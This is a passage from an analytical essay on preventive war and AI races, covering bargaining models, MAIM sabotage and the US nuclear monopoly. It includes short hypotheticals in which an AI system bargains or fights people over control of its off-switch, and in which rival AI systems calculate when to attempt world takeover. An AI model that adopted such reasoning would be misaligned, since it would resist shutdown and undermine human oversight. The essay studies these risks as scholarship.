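With a six-month lead, the attacker has an 18% chance of winning. It should wait if it expects the balance to hold, and attack if it expects a rival to overtake it. In the second case, the attack would probably fail, but on average it would be worth 0.22, slightly more than the 0.2 from waiting.

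If both sides expect the leader to pull further ahead, the leader becomes more willing to wait and the follower less willing. A follower six months behind has only about a 1% chance of conquering the leader, so attempting conquest makes sense only if waiting would leave the follower with almost nothing. The follower may have a much better chance of slowing the leader down.

### A growing lead

An attacker whose lead is growing can improve its odds by waiting. It should wait as long as the improvement is worth more than what it loses by delaying victory. Suppose the base-case attacker discounts the future at 5% a year and its lead grows by six months a year. It should wait until its lead reaches about 28 months, although 11.6 months would be enough to justify attacking if the lead were constant. At a discount rate of 20%, it should wait until its lead reaches about 23 months.

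These figures assume that nothing goes wrong while the attacker waits. If a rival has a 20% chance each year of a breakthrough that leaves the attacker with 0.2, the patient attacker should attack at about 20 months instead of 28. A leader is therefore most likely to attack when it thinks its lead is near its peak.

Rising states sometimes attack rather than wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War, which the standard models don't predict. Japan is easier to explain, because although its economy had grown for decades, by 1941 an American oil embargo had led its leaders to expect a much bleaker future than past growth suggested.

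Waiting can also be expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. If deterrence took a fifth of the base-case attacker's resources every year, W would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and the required lead would fall to 9.8 months.

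### The peace a declining state fears

A low W explains why a declining state might prefer war to its present prospects, but its rival could improve those prospects by offering a deal. War destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some division that both prefer to fighting, as in the earlier example of two parties dividing $100. A rising state has an especially strong motive to make an offer, because it would rather not fight while it is still weak.

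Fearon argues that such offers fail when the rising state can't bind itself to honour them. Once it is stronger, it can demand new terms that the other side will have to accept. On this account, a declining state can attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of much of the world's oil would have given it great leverage.

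How large must the shift in power be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning a war, Δ the amount by which that chance will increase, and d the share of the total that war destroys. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)(1 − d).

If it waits, the rising state will demand as much as it could then expect from war, which leaves the declining state with

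1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

For very patient states, fighting now is better when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys 20% of the total, the shift must exceed 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. If war destroys 40%, the shift must exceed 67 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough.

The decision to fight now depends on how far a state's chance of winning is about to fall, not on its present chance, so a state may fight even though it will probably lose. If war destroys a fifth of the total, fighting now is better only when the chance will fall by more than 25 points. For a state whose chance is about to fall from 30% to 4%, fighting now is worth 0.24 of the total and waiting about 0.23. A state that starts with a 20% chance can't lose 25 points, so it should accept the decline. Even when it is helpless, its rival will leave it 0.2 rather than fight.

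That last result holds only if the winner of a war would still suffer significant losses. A rival with an overwhelming advantage, in Delaney's sense, could take everything with almost no losses, so it would have no reason to leave the weaker state anything. A state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage would do better to fight today, even with only a 5% chance of winning. The prospect of an overwhelming advantage is therefore much more dangerous than that of a merely decisive one.

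### Why speed matters

A rising state can make up for some of a declining state's coming losses by making concessions early. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall steadily from 60% to 20%, war destroys a fifth of the total, and the declining state discounts the future at 5% a year. Fighting now is worth 0.48 of the total to the declining state. The most its rival can offer is the whole total until the shift is complete, and then the 0.36 share that the new balance of power implies.

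| Time the shift takes | Value of the best offer | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 4.2 years | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 years | 0.61 | 0.48 |

If the shift in power takes ten years, the rising state can prevent war by conceding much less than everything, but if it takes only one, even conceding everything isn't enough. Faster progress in AI therefore makes preventive war more likely, even if the final balance of power is the same.

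Concessions can also shift power themselves. Powell discusses an earlier result of Fearon's, in which a state makes one territorial concession after another without ever fighting, as long as each changes the military balance only slightly. If one concession includes a mountain pass that would decide the next war, the state may fight rather than give it up. In Powell's version, the same condition for war applies as before, so if war destroys a fifth of the total, giving up the pass must change the odds by about 25 points to cause a war.

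Goldstein expects shifts in power to be a serious obstacle to peace between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities may increase quickly and in jumps. An off-switch, like a mountain pass, gives whoever controls it an advantage in a conflict. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning a conflict with an AI system while they control the switch, and 40% without it. If the conflict would destroy a fifth of what both sides value, people should fight rather than hand the switch over, even if the system sincerely offers a generous share in return. A gradual transfer, one data centre at a time, could avoid a sudden shift in power, though it might leave people with very little.

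Bargaining might be easier for an AI system if developers could build it to provably keep its promises, and people could check this. The commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe would then disappear for the system's side of the bargain, but people would still need a way to make their own promises credible.

### Mutual fear

In all these cases power shifts because of growth or concessions, but it can also shift because one side lets the other strike first. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The prospect of a long future together doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't punish the other for breaking the peace.

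Suppose each of two states has a 65% chance of winning if it attacks first and 35% if it defends, and war destroys a fifth of the total. Each can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the total from attacking first. Two shares of 0.52 exceed the total, so no division leaves both sides content to wait. If the first striker's chance were 60%, each could expect 0.48, and an equal split would be stable.

Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. His argument is less reassuring about a new technology, because if AI created a large first-strike advantage within a few months, states would have no record of living peacefully with it.

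In the extreme case, which Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", whichever side attacks first can destroy the other without suffering retaliation. Attack can then be rational even if neither side wants conquest. Suppose each side values peace at 100, striking first at 95 and being the victim at 0. In Ellsberg's terms, its critical risk is (100 − 95)/100, so it should attack if it sees more than a 5% chance that the other will. Knowing that the other side is making the same calculation may be enough to push its estimate above 5%. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. According to Fearon, Powell has argued elsewhere that fully rational adversaries wouldn't fall into such a spiral, but few people would want to rely on that when a 5% risk is enough to justify attacking.

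In Sotala's example, two AI systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. This adds a further pressure, because both sides' odds improve while they wait. Game theorists study a similar problem as a duel. Two people, each with one bullet, walk towards each other, and their aim improves as they get closer. If one shoots and misses, the other can safely walk up before shooting.

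A duellist who lets the opponent shoot first wins if that shot misses, which has probability 1 − q if the opponent's chance of hitting is q. Shooting first is therefore better once the duellist's own chance of hitting exceeds 1 − q. Two equally good duellists should both shoot when their chance of hitting reaches 50%, although either would wait for near certainty against an unarmed target. If one is always twice as accurate as the other, both should shoot when their chances reach 67% and 33%.

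Sotala's AI systems could be in the same position. A system with no rival might prepare quietly until it was almost sure to succeed, but one with an equal rival might attack at even odds. If it learned late that its rival already had a 95% chance of success, it should attack if its own chance was above 5%. Competition between AI systems could therefore lead to earlier attacks that are more likely to fail. The duel leaves out deals, but two AI systems that could verify each other's commitments might prefer to divide the prize.

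### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But if both assumptions are true, America's rivals have a strong reason to stop it from winning, which creates a risk of war between great powers.

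AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think states can turn this danger into a form of deterrence. Their report *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Since every state expects this, none should try. They also argue that rivals would have reason to intervene whether or not the project kept control of its AI, because both outcomes would threaten them equally.

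To see when sabotage is rational, suppose a lagging state holds 0.4 of the world's resources and would have nothing if the leader dominated it. Successful sabotage would leave it with 0.3 after the leader retaliated, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0.05.

| Chance it sees of domination | W | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Any |
| 70% | 0.12 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.20 | 60% |
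| 25% or less | 0.30 or more | None is enough |

The leader would find it hard to deter a state that is losing the race by threatening to attack its data centres in return. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that such a state might happily give up a less valuable asset to destroy a more valuable one of its opponent's. The leader would have to threaten something worse than a similar attack, but the state may not believe a threat of major war over a damaged data centre.

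Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also be able to block the attack, so each side would be under pressure to strike early on ambiguous evidence. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain from attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so.

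Delaney collects replies to some of these points. Deterrence can work without a clear threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. An attacker could also begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the other side where the attacker's limits were and leave time to negotiate. The most advanced computing hardware is concentrated in relatively few places, which makes it easier to attack. But China might expect to catch up by copying American systems, and then it would have no need to attack.

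Delaney points out that if AI progress is too fast, China may not notice the danger in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive advantage. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond. In the example above, when the shift took less than about four years, the rising state could not offer enough to prevent an attack. A transition of intermediate speed may therefore be the most dangerous, because the rival has enough time to attack but the rising state has too little to offer it.

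Delaney's three estimates (70%, 60% and 60%) gave a 25% chance that such attacks would slow AI development. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which matters just as much to anyone hoping that MAIM will keep the peace. The estimates aren't independent because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response, and the United States may not race openly if it expects to back down.

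### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The decision rule suggests a reason for the second finding. Suppose a state has an 18-month lead and expects to lose that lead. On the base-case curve it has an 82% chance of winning, so attacking is worth about 0.83, far more than the 0.5 the state would have at parity. A state 18 months behind has almost no chance of winning and would have to settle for sabotage. The monopolist also knows that its technology works, while the state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

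A monopolist with a growing lead has less reason to attack, and the one past example, the American nuclear monopoly, ended without a war despite calls for a preventive one. But Burdette and Demelash's ranking suggests that the leader may attack first, and may do so when its rival has nearly caught up, a danger that people debating MAIM tend to overlook.

Their first finding and MAIM differ less than they appear to. An effective campaign of cyberattacks could delay a project by months without starting what most people would call a war. Delaney's 25% estimate is about delay, so it could be right even if war is very unlikely.

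### Wrong beliefs about the lead

Governments can act only on what they believe about the lead. Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that political leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual pace of progress or what AGI will really do. In the sabotage example, if the true chance that the leading state will dominate is 10%, the lagging state would do better to wait, however likely the sabotage is to succeed. But if its government believes the chance of domination is 70%, then given that belief it should attack with a 28% chance of success.

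Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI while its rival feels insecure. This is hard for the United States because the government has little influence on the discussion compared with AI companies, which attract investment by making large claims. Mazarr sees little sign that Chinese experts expect a sudden strategic defeat. He says that, according to most reports, they see AI as a gradual contest in which using the technology matters as much as having the best model.

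Errors about the present balance can cause wars as well. In Fearon's $100 example, war costs each side $20. If each side is certain that it would win, each values war at $80 and no division can satisfy both. The same is true if each puts its own chance of winning above 70%, because each then expects more than $50 from war.

Two rational states with the same information should agree about the odds, so Fearon attributes their disagreement to the information they hide. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians thought the Japanese military was far inferior to their own. Japan was willing to compromise, but it couldn't correct the mistake. The Russians would have had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI developer has the same problem. It could prove that its system can break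 into a rival's networks by revealing the method, but the rival would then fix the weakness.

Better information doesn't always prevent war, though. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Similarly, W would fall if a government discovered that its rival was about to gain an overwhelming advantage and meant to use it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in Kreps and colleagues about whether faster AI development would be safer. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Powell's model counts against Kreps's view. Speed may shorten the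 period of uncertainty, but it also makes the shift in power harder to compensate for, even when both sides know exactly how close each is to AGI.

### Promising not to dominate

One way to discourage an attack is to raise the rival's W by convincing it that the leader won't use its advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. Even if the United States cared nothing for its rivals, it would gain from convincing them, because it would avoid a preventive war.

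A future superpower may not care about the promises it makes today. A government that breaks its word usually damages its reputation, but this matters less if it no longer needs other countries' cooperation. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem", and Powell describes the same problem.

A leader can't prove that its intentions are peaceful by making a sacrifice. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 0.1 to a peaceful leader and 0.5 to one that plans to dominate everyone later. The second leader gains more from the extra time, so it will make any sacrifice that the first would make. Its rivals therefore learn nothing about its intentions from the sacrifice.

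A deposit works better in principle. The leader could hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. If domination were worth 0.4 more to the leader than coexistence, the deposit would have to be worth more than 0.4 to it. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal, but such arrangements have little precedent. The holder would also have to be able to keep the deposit from a state that could dominate the world.

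The United States could also try to make domination impossible, for example by training its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Users can often get current systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, so the refusals might not hold. Even if they did, a rival would have to confirm that no secret data centre was running a system without the restriction. And a system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

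These problems would probably defeat any attempt to reassure a rival that was certain of American supremacy and hostile intentions. Real governments are less certain, and a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it. In the sabotage example, the lagging state won't attack if it puts the chance of domination at 25% or less. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70% chance that the United States will get it. The United States then only has to convince it that the chance of the advantage being used to dominate it is no more than about 51%. An imperfect promise might be enough, and it may only need to last until the rival catches up.

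### Making an attack less useful

The other main remedy is resilience, which doesn't depend on trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable, and aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes a similar combination of resilience, better intelligence and mutual promises not to attack AI projects.

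Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment will give one side absolute dominance. Small steps make bargaining easier, but only if there is enough time between them, because a thousand steps in one year would still be a rapid shift in power.

Mueller notes that most measures to protect data centres add little offensive power, so they shouldn't frighten a rival much. But they can be expensive, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. They also conflict with one way a leader could reassure its rival, which is to deliberately leave its AI projects open to sabotage so that the rival could still stop it later. Delaney says people who want MAIM to work might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, because rivals that can see into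 a project and disrupt it electronically have less need for missiles.

The period before the defences are ready may be especially dangerous. Suppose the lagging state puts the chance of domination at 60%, so it needs a 44% chance of success to justify sabotage. If sabotage has a 50% chance of working today but would have only a 20% chance once the leader had protected its data centres, the lagging state should attack before that work is finished. The leader therefore has reason to start protecting its projects early, before its rival feels threatened, and to offer reassurance at the same time.

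Resilience is safer when it belongs to the side that is falling behind. Suppose better defences would leave the lagging state with 0.2 instead of nothing if it were dominated. At the same 60% chance of domination, its W would rise from 0.16 to 0.28, and the state would need a 92% chance of success to justify sabotage. The leader would also have less to gain from attacking. A secure second strike and protected power grids and networks all have this effect. A leader that mainly wants to avoid war therefore has some reason to tolerate, or even welcome, its rival's defences.

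## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (Carnegie Council talk, 2010). It expected to lose the monopoly but did not attack. The government has since declassified many of its war plans and damage estimates, so we know a good deal about what an attack could have done and what American leaders thought of attacking.

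### Bombs and bombers

The United States tested its first atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did. On the base-case curve, a lead that long would make victory practically certain. But for most of that time the United States had very few bombs.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
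| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, released in the 1990s, gives lower counts of American nuclear weapons than Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The official figures are probably more reliable, but the stockpile was small until 1948 by either count.

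Delivering the bombs was also hard. Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the military balance and the Berlin crisis, reports that only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb before mid-1948. They needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day. At that rate, preparing the 50 bombs available in 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack, and not one crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

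*Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a 1947 war plan called Broiler that would have dropped 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. The United States had 13 bombs that year. The planners assumed at least 100, partly because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the real number from most officers. Crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some targets. They would also have struggled to find their targets, because their target folders were out of date and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

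### What an attack would have achieved

In October 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon answered in May 1949. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), examined a plan to attack 70 cities in about 30 days. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee expected oil refining to suffer most and aviation fuel to run short soon.

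They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The industrial losses would not be permanent, and for most Soviet citizens the bombing would confirm their government's propaganda and make them more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although it would weaken as its fuel and equipment ran out.

These estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the committee's instructions were to ignore the chances of delivery. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the conclusions but called the psychological ones informed opinions on a controversial subject. They also thought such heavy damage in so short a time would slow Soviet recovery considerably. Holloway notes that the next emergency war plan, Offtackle, assumed that an atomic attack on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

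The Soviet Union had recently survived the Second World War, which killed about 27 million of its people, ten times Harmon's estimate. One commenter in Katja Grace's reading group argued from the Soviet recovery after 1941 that losing a few cities would not have crippled the country and might have prompted Stalin to seize the rest of Europe. Another thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. This second scenario seems implausible, because the United States had nine bombs at the end of 1946 and built only four more the following year.

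Western armies could not have stopped a Soviet advance. Avey cites a British estimate from March 1949 that the West could muster about ten divisions. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home. NSC 20/4, a policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948, said Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but Avey judges that the errors were too small to change the conclusion.

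### The advocates of a strike

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, made the most carefully argued case for using the monopoly. He wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. As Kenneth Blackwell explains in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, Russell was prepared to see the threat carried out. He thought a one-sided nuclear war would be terrible but might prevent a much worse one in which both sides had the bomb. In a 1948 letter, he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun and devastate Western Europe first, but thought the war would be worth it.

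Russell dropped the idea after the Soviet test and later played down having held it. Quester thinks the change may have been more logical than it looked, because once Stalin could destroy London or New York, threatening war was no longer a way to avoid a two-sided nuclear war.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, reached a similar conclusion because he thought war with the Soviet Union was close to inevitable, which left little reason to wait while it grew stronger. In the terms of the decision rule, he put a very low value on waiting, whereas Russell put a very high value on victory. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine, von Neumann said in 1950, after the monopoly had ended, that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

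Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged the West in 1948 to press for a settlement while it alone had the bomb. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the US Air War College, argued that a country building forces to destroy another had already committed an act of war, so attacking those forces was defence. His superiors removed him in 1950 after he recommended preventive war in an interview. The secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, had just called in a Boston speech for a willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

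Historians disagree about how much support these ideas had. Quester, in the Pentagon Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), finds it remarkable how few responsible people even raised the possibility. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Wasting Asset* (1988–89), finds such thinking surprisingly widespread between 1945 and 1954. Gentile, in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), also finds it in official papers. In December 1947, for instance, the board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini advised the government to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy inflicted serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House with that advice marked for the president's attention.

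Part of this disagreement is about what counts as preventive war. The Bikini board wanted permission to strike an enemy that was preparing to attack, which is closer to pre-emption than to starting a war in 1947 to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Truman rejected preventive war outright. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to prevent a Soviet bomb by agreement. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

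The Soviet Union replied that the United States should destroy its bombs before negotiating inspections. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Stalin had several reasons to reject the plan. Dialogue Review points out that he would have had no veto, so the American-led majority could easily have outvoted him. Foreign inspectors would have opened up a closed society, and he had been trying to build a bomb since 1943. Quester adds that the plan might have preserved the American advantage even if everyone obeyed it. Only the Americans had built a bomb, so they would probably have won the race to build the next one if the agreement collapsed.

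The order of the steps made trust harder. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its secrecy and its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had to disarm before it could check on anyone else. This is the commitment problem in Powell's model. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a history by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against him, and Truman discovered that pursuing cooperation would be political suicide, especially after the public learned about Soviet atomic spies.

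Russell would have backed the plan with an ultimatum. Quester asks why the United States didn't issue one, given that it had just forced Japan to accept disarmament and occupation. But Japan was already blockaded and close to defeat when the United States dropped the atomic bombs, and unlike the Soviet Union, it had no army that could retaliate by taking Paris.

### Which term explains the restraint?

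To apply the decision rule, suppose the United States expected to keep half the world's resources if it waited (W = 0.5), to have 0.6 after a victory and 0.3 after a failed attack. The numbers are invented, but they fit the war its planners expected. V is only a little above W because victory would come after a long war that ruined Europe. F is well above zero because Soviet forces could take America's allies but could hardly touch America itself. Then

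p* = (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.3) ≈ 0.67.

| Change to the example | p* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Bombing alone forces a quick surrender (V = 0.9) | 0.33 |
| The government has square-root utility | 0.70 |
| The government has utility −1/x | 0.80 |
| A failed attack ruins the United States (F = 0.05) | 0.82 |
| Waiting looks more dangerous (W = 0.4) | 0.33 |

**Chance of victory.** The United States was unlikely to win quickly, but it had a reasonable chance of winning eventually. In 1949 its economy was still between two and three times the size of the Soviet economy. The planners expected to retreat from continental Europe, bomb Soviet industry and mobilise an army to return, much as the Allies had done against Germany. If they thought their chance of winning such a war was above two thirds, poor odds alone would not explain why the United States did not attack.

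The expected loss of Western Europe explains more of why the United States did not attack. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to retaliate with, but its army could respond to an attack by invading Western Europe, which gave it something like a second strike without nuclear weapons. An American president who attacked would have exposed the countries he most wanted to protect to invasion, and then to years of fighting to free them.

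Risk aversion makes less difference here than in the base case, because a failed attack would not have destroyed the United States. Square-root utility raises the threshold only from 0.67 to 0.70. The commenter's gamble discussed earlier, between American hegemony and American destruction, therefore doesn't describe Truman's choice. Soviet citizens and Western Europeans were most at risk of destruction.

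The United States could have recovered from a failed attack, which should have encouraged it to attack, but the Soviet Union could have recovered too. According to Blackwell, Quester doubts that a preventive war would have permanently settled the problem of nuclear weapons. To make victory last, the Americans would have had to occupy or inspect the largest country in the world, or be ready to bomb it again.

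Truman cared about the bomb's victims. In 1948 he told his advisers that it was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Yet the same year he approved NSC 30, a policy that required the country to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and he told Forrestal he would use them if necessary. The Harmon report's estimate of 2.7 million deaths would have applied whichever side started the war.

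Truman's government refused to start a war. Quester thinks the most important reason was that Americans saw themselves as people who fought back when attacked, as they had after Pearl Harbor. He thinks a liberal democracy could not have begun a war of mass destruction in cold blood. This looks more like a rule against attacking first than a disadvantage to be weighed against the benefits. Such a rule would explain why someone could plan the destruction of 70 cities and still find preventive war unthinkable.

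**Value of waiting.** American leaders didn't think time was running out quickly. In July 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. Few senior officials expected a deliberate Soviet attack, and the diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was more patient than Hitler and that Soviet communism would eventually collapse if the West contained it. Soviet behaviour gave this view some support, and the monopoly was already helping the United States without a war. Avey notes that Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped his demands on Turkey and accepted defeat in the Berlin blockade rather than escalate.

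Quester objects that an expected wait of five or ten years for a Soviet bomb should not have been so reassuring, since governments now worry about nuclear programmes that might take as long. The objection is fair if the danger would last for decades, but it also depends on the bomb being intolerable, which Kennan denied in his forecast.

The losses expected even in victory and the benefits of waiting are enough to explain why a calculating government would not have attacked before 1949. Unwillingness to start a war probably explains why the US government made so little effort to find out whether an attack could become worthwhile. These motives are hard to separate because they all supported the same policy. In April 1950, the policy review NSC 68 combined two of them, stating that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

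### Did the United States have a decisive advantage?

The American monopoly is often cited as a decisive strategic advantage that its holder declined to use. The best evidence for this reading is that Soviet leaders privately worried about an American nuclear attack, even though Stalin dismissed the bomb in public. The United States could also have widened its lead further. For the 1950 budget, the armed services asked for $29 billion, and Truman allowed about half. The country built 4 bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949. Some of the increase came from more efficient designs tested in 1948, but a government determined to dominate the world would surely have tried to move faster.

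Later American restraint also supports this reading. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few ways to deliver them to American cities. The Eisenhower administration considered preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954. A shortage of bombs can't explain that decision, although by then a war could also have led to nuclear attacks on Europe.

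The other reading is that the United States never had a decisive advantage during the monopoly. Harmon's report is strong evidence for this, especially because the committee assumed perfect delivery. It also had no obvious reason to understate the bomb's effects, since it recommended preparing to drop as many as possible early in a war. LeMay's failed exercise suggests that the real damage would have been smaller than the committee estimated. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues more broadly that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

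Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as one that gives the means for complete world domination. By that definition, the United States did not have one from 1945 to at least 1948. It expected to lose Western Europe within six months of a war starting, so it could not have dominated the world even if it could destroy Moscow. 1949 is less clear, because the American nuclear stockpile more than tripled that year. The United States might have built a decisive advantage if it had spent the late 1940s trying to, but it chose not to.

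The American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that a state with an overwhelming lead would refrain from using it. It is better evidence that a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world may not be enough to dominate other states, and that a state may choose not to build what it would need to do so.

### The Chinese bomb, 1963 and 1964

The American margin over China was far larger. In 1964 the American stockpile had a yield of about 17,000 megatons, some 4,000 times its 1949 yield, and China had no nuclear weapons. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, uses declassified papers to reconstruct what happened.

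President Kennedy seriously considered stopping the Chinese programme. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance very little, since China would still be vulnerable to overwhelming retaliation. An attack might miss facilities the Americans hadn't found, and China could rebuild the ones they destroyed. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that time, though they would reconsider if fighting broke out for other reasons. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

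The decision rule shows why the huge American lead mattered so little. Suppose that waiting was worth 0.5 to the United States, that a successful strike would raise this to 0.505 by delaying the Chinese bomb for a few years, and that a strike that led to a wider war would lower it to 0.4. Attacking would then have been rational only if the chance of success exceeded 0.1/0.105, or about 95%. More American warheads would not have helped find hidden factories or made a short delay more valuable.

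This episode also counts against Quester's explanation, at least in its strongest form. Officials of the same liberal democracy discussed an unprovoked attack for more than a year and mostly rejected it on practical grounds. But they were considering raids on a few installations rather than the destruction of dozens of cities, so the moral objection may have been weaker.

### Other attackers

Much of the American restraint depended on circumstances and values that another attacker might lack. The United States had allies within reach of the Soviet army and wanted to keep them free. An attacker that didn't care about Western Europe would have had a higher V. The United States was also rich and secure, so waiting was attractive. Quester asks what Stalin would have done with a monopoly, and nobody can answer that from Truman's behaviour.

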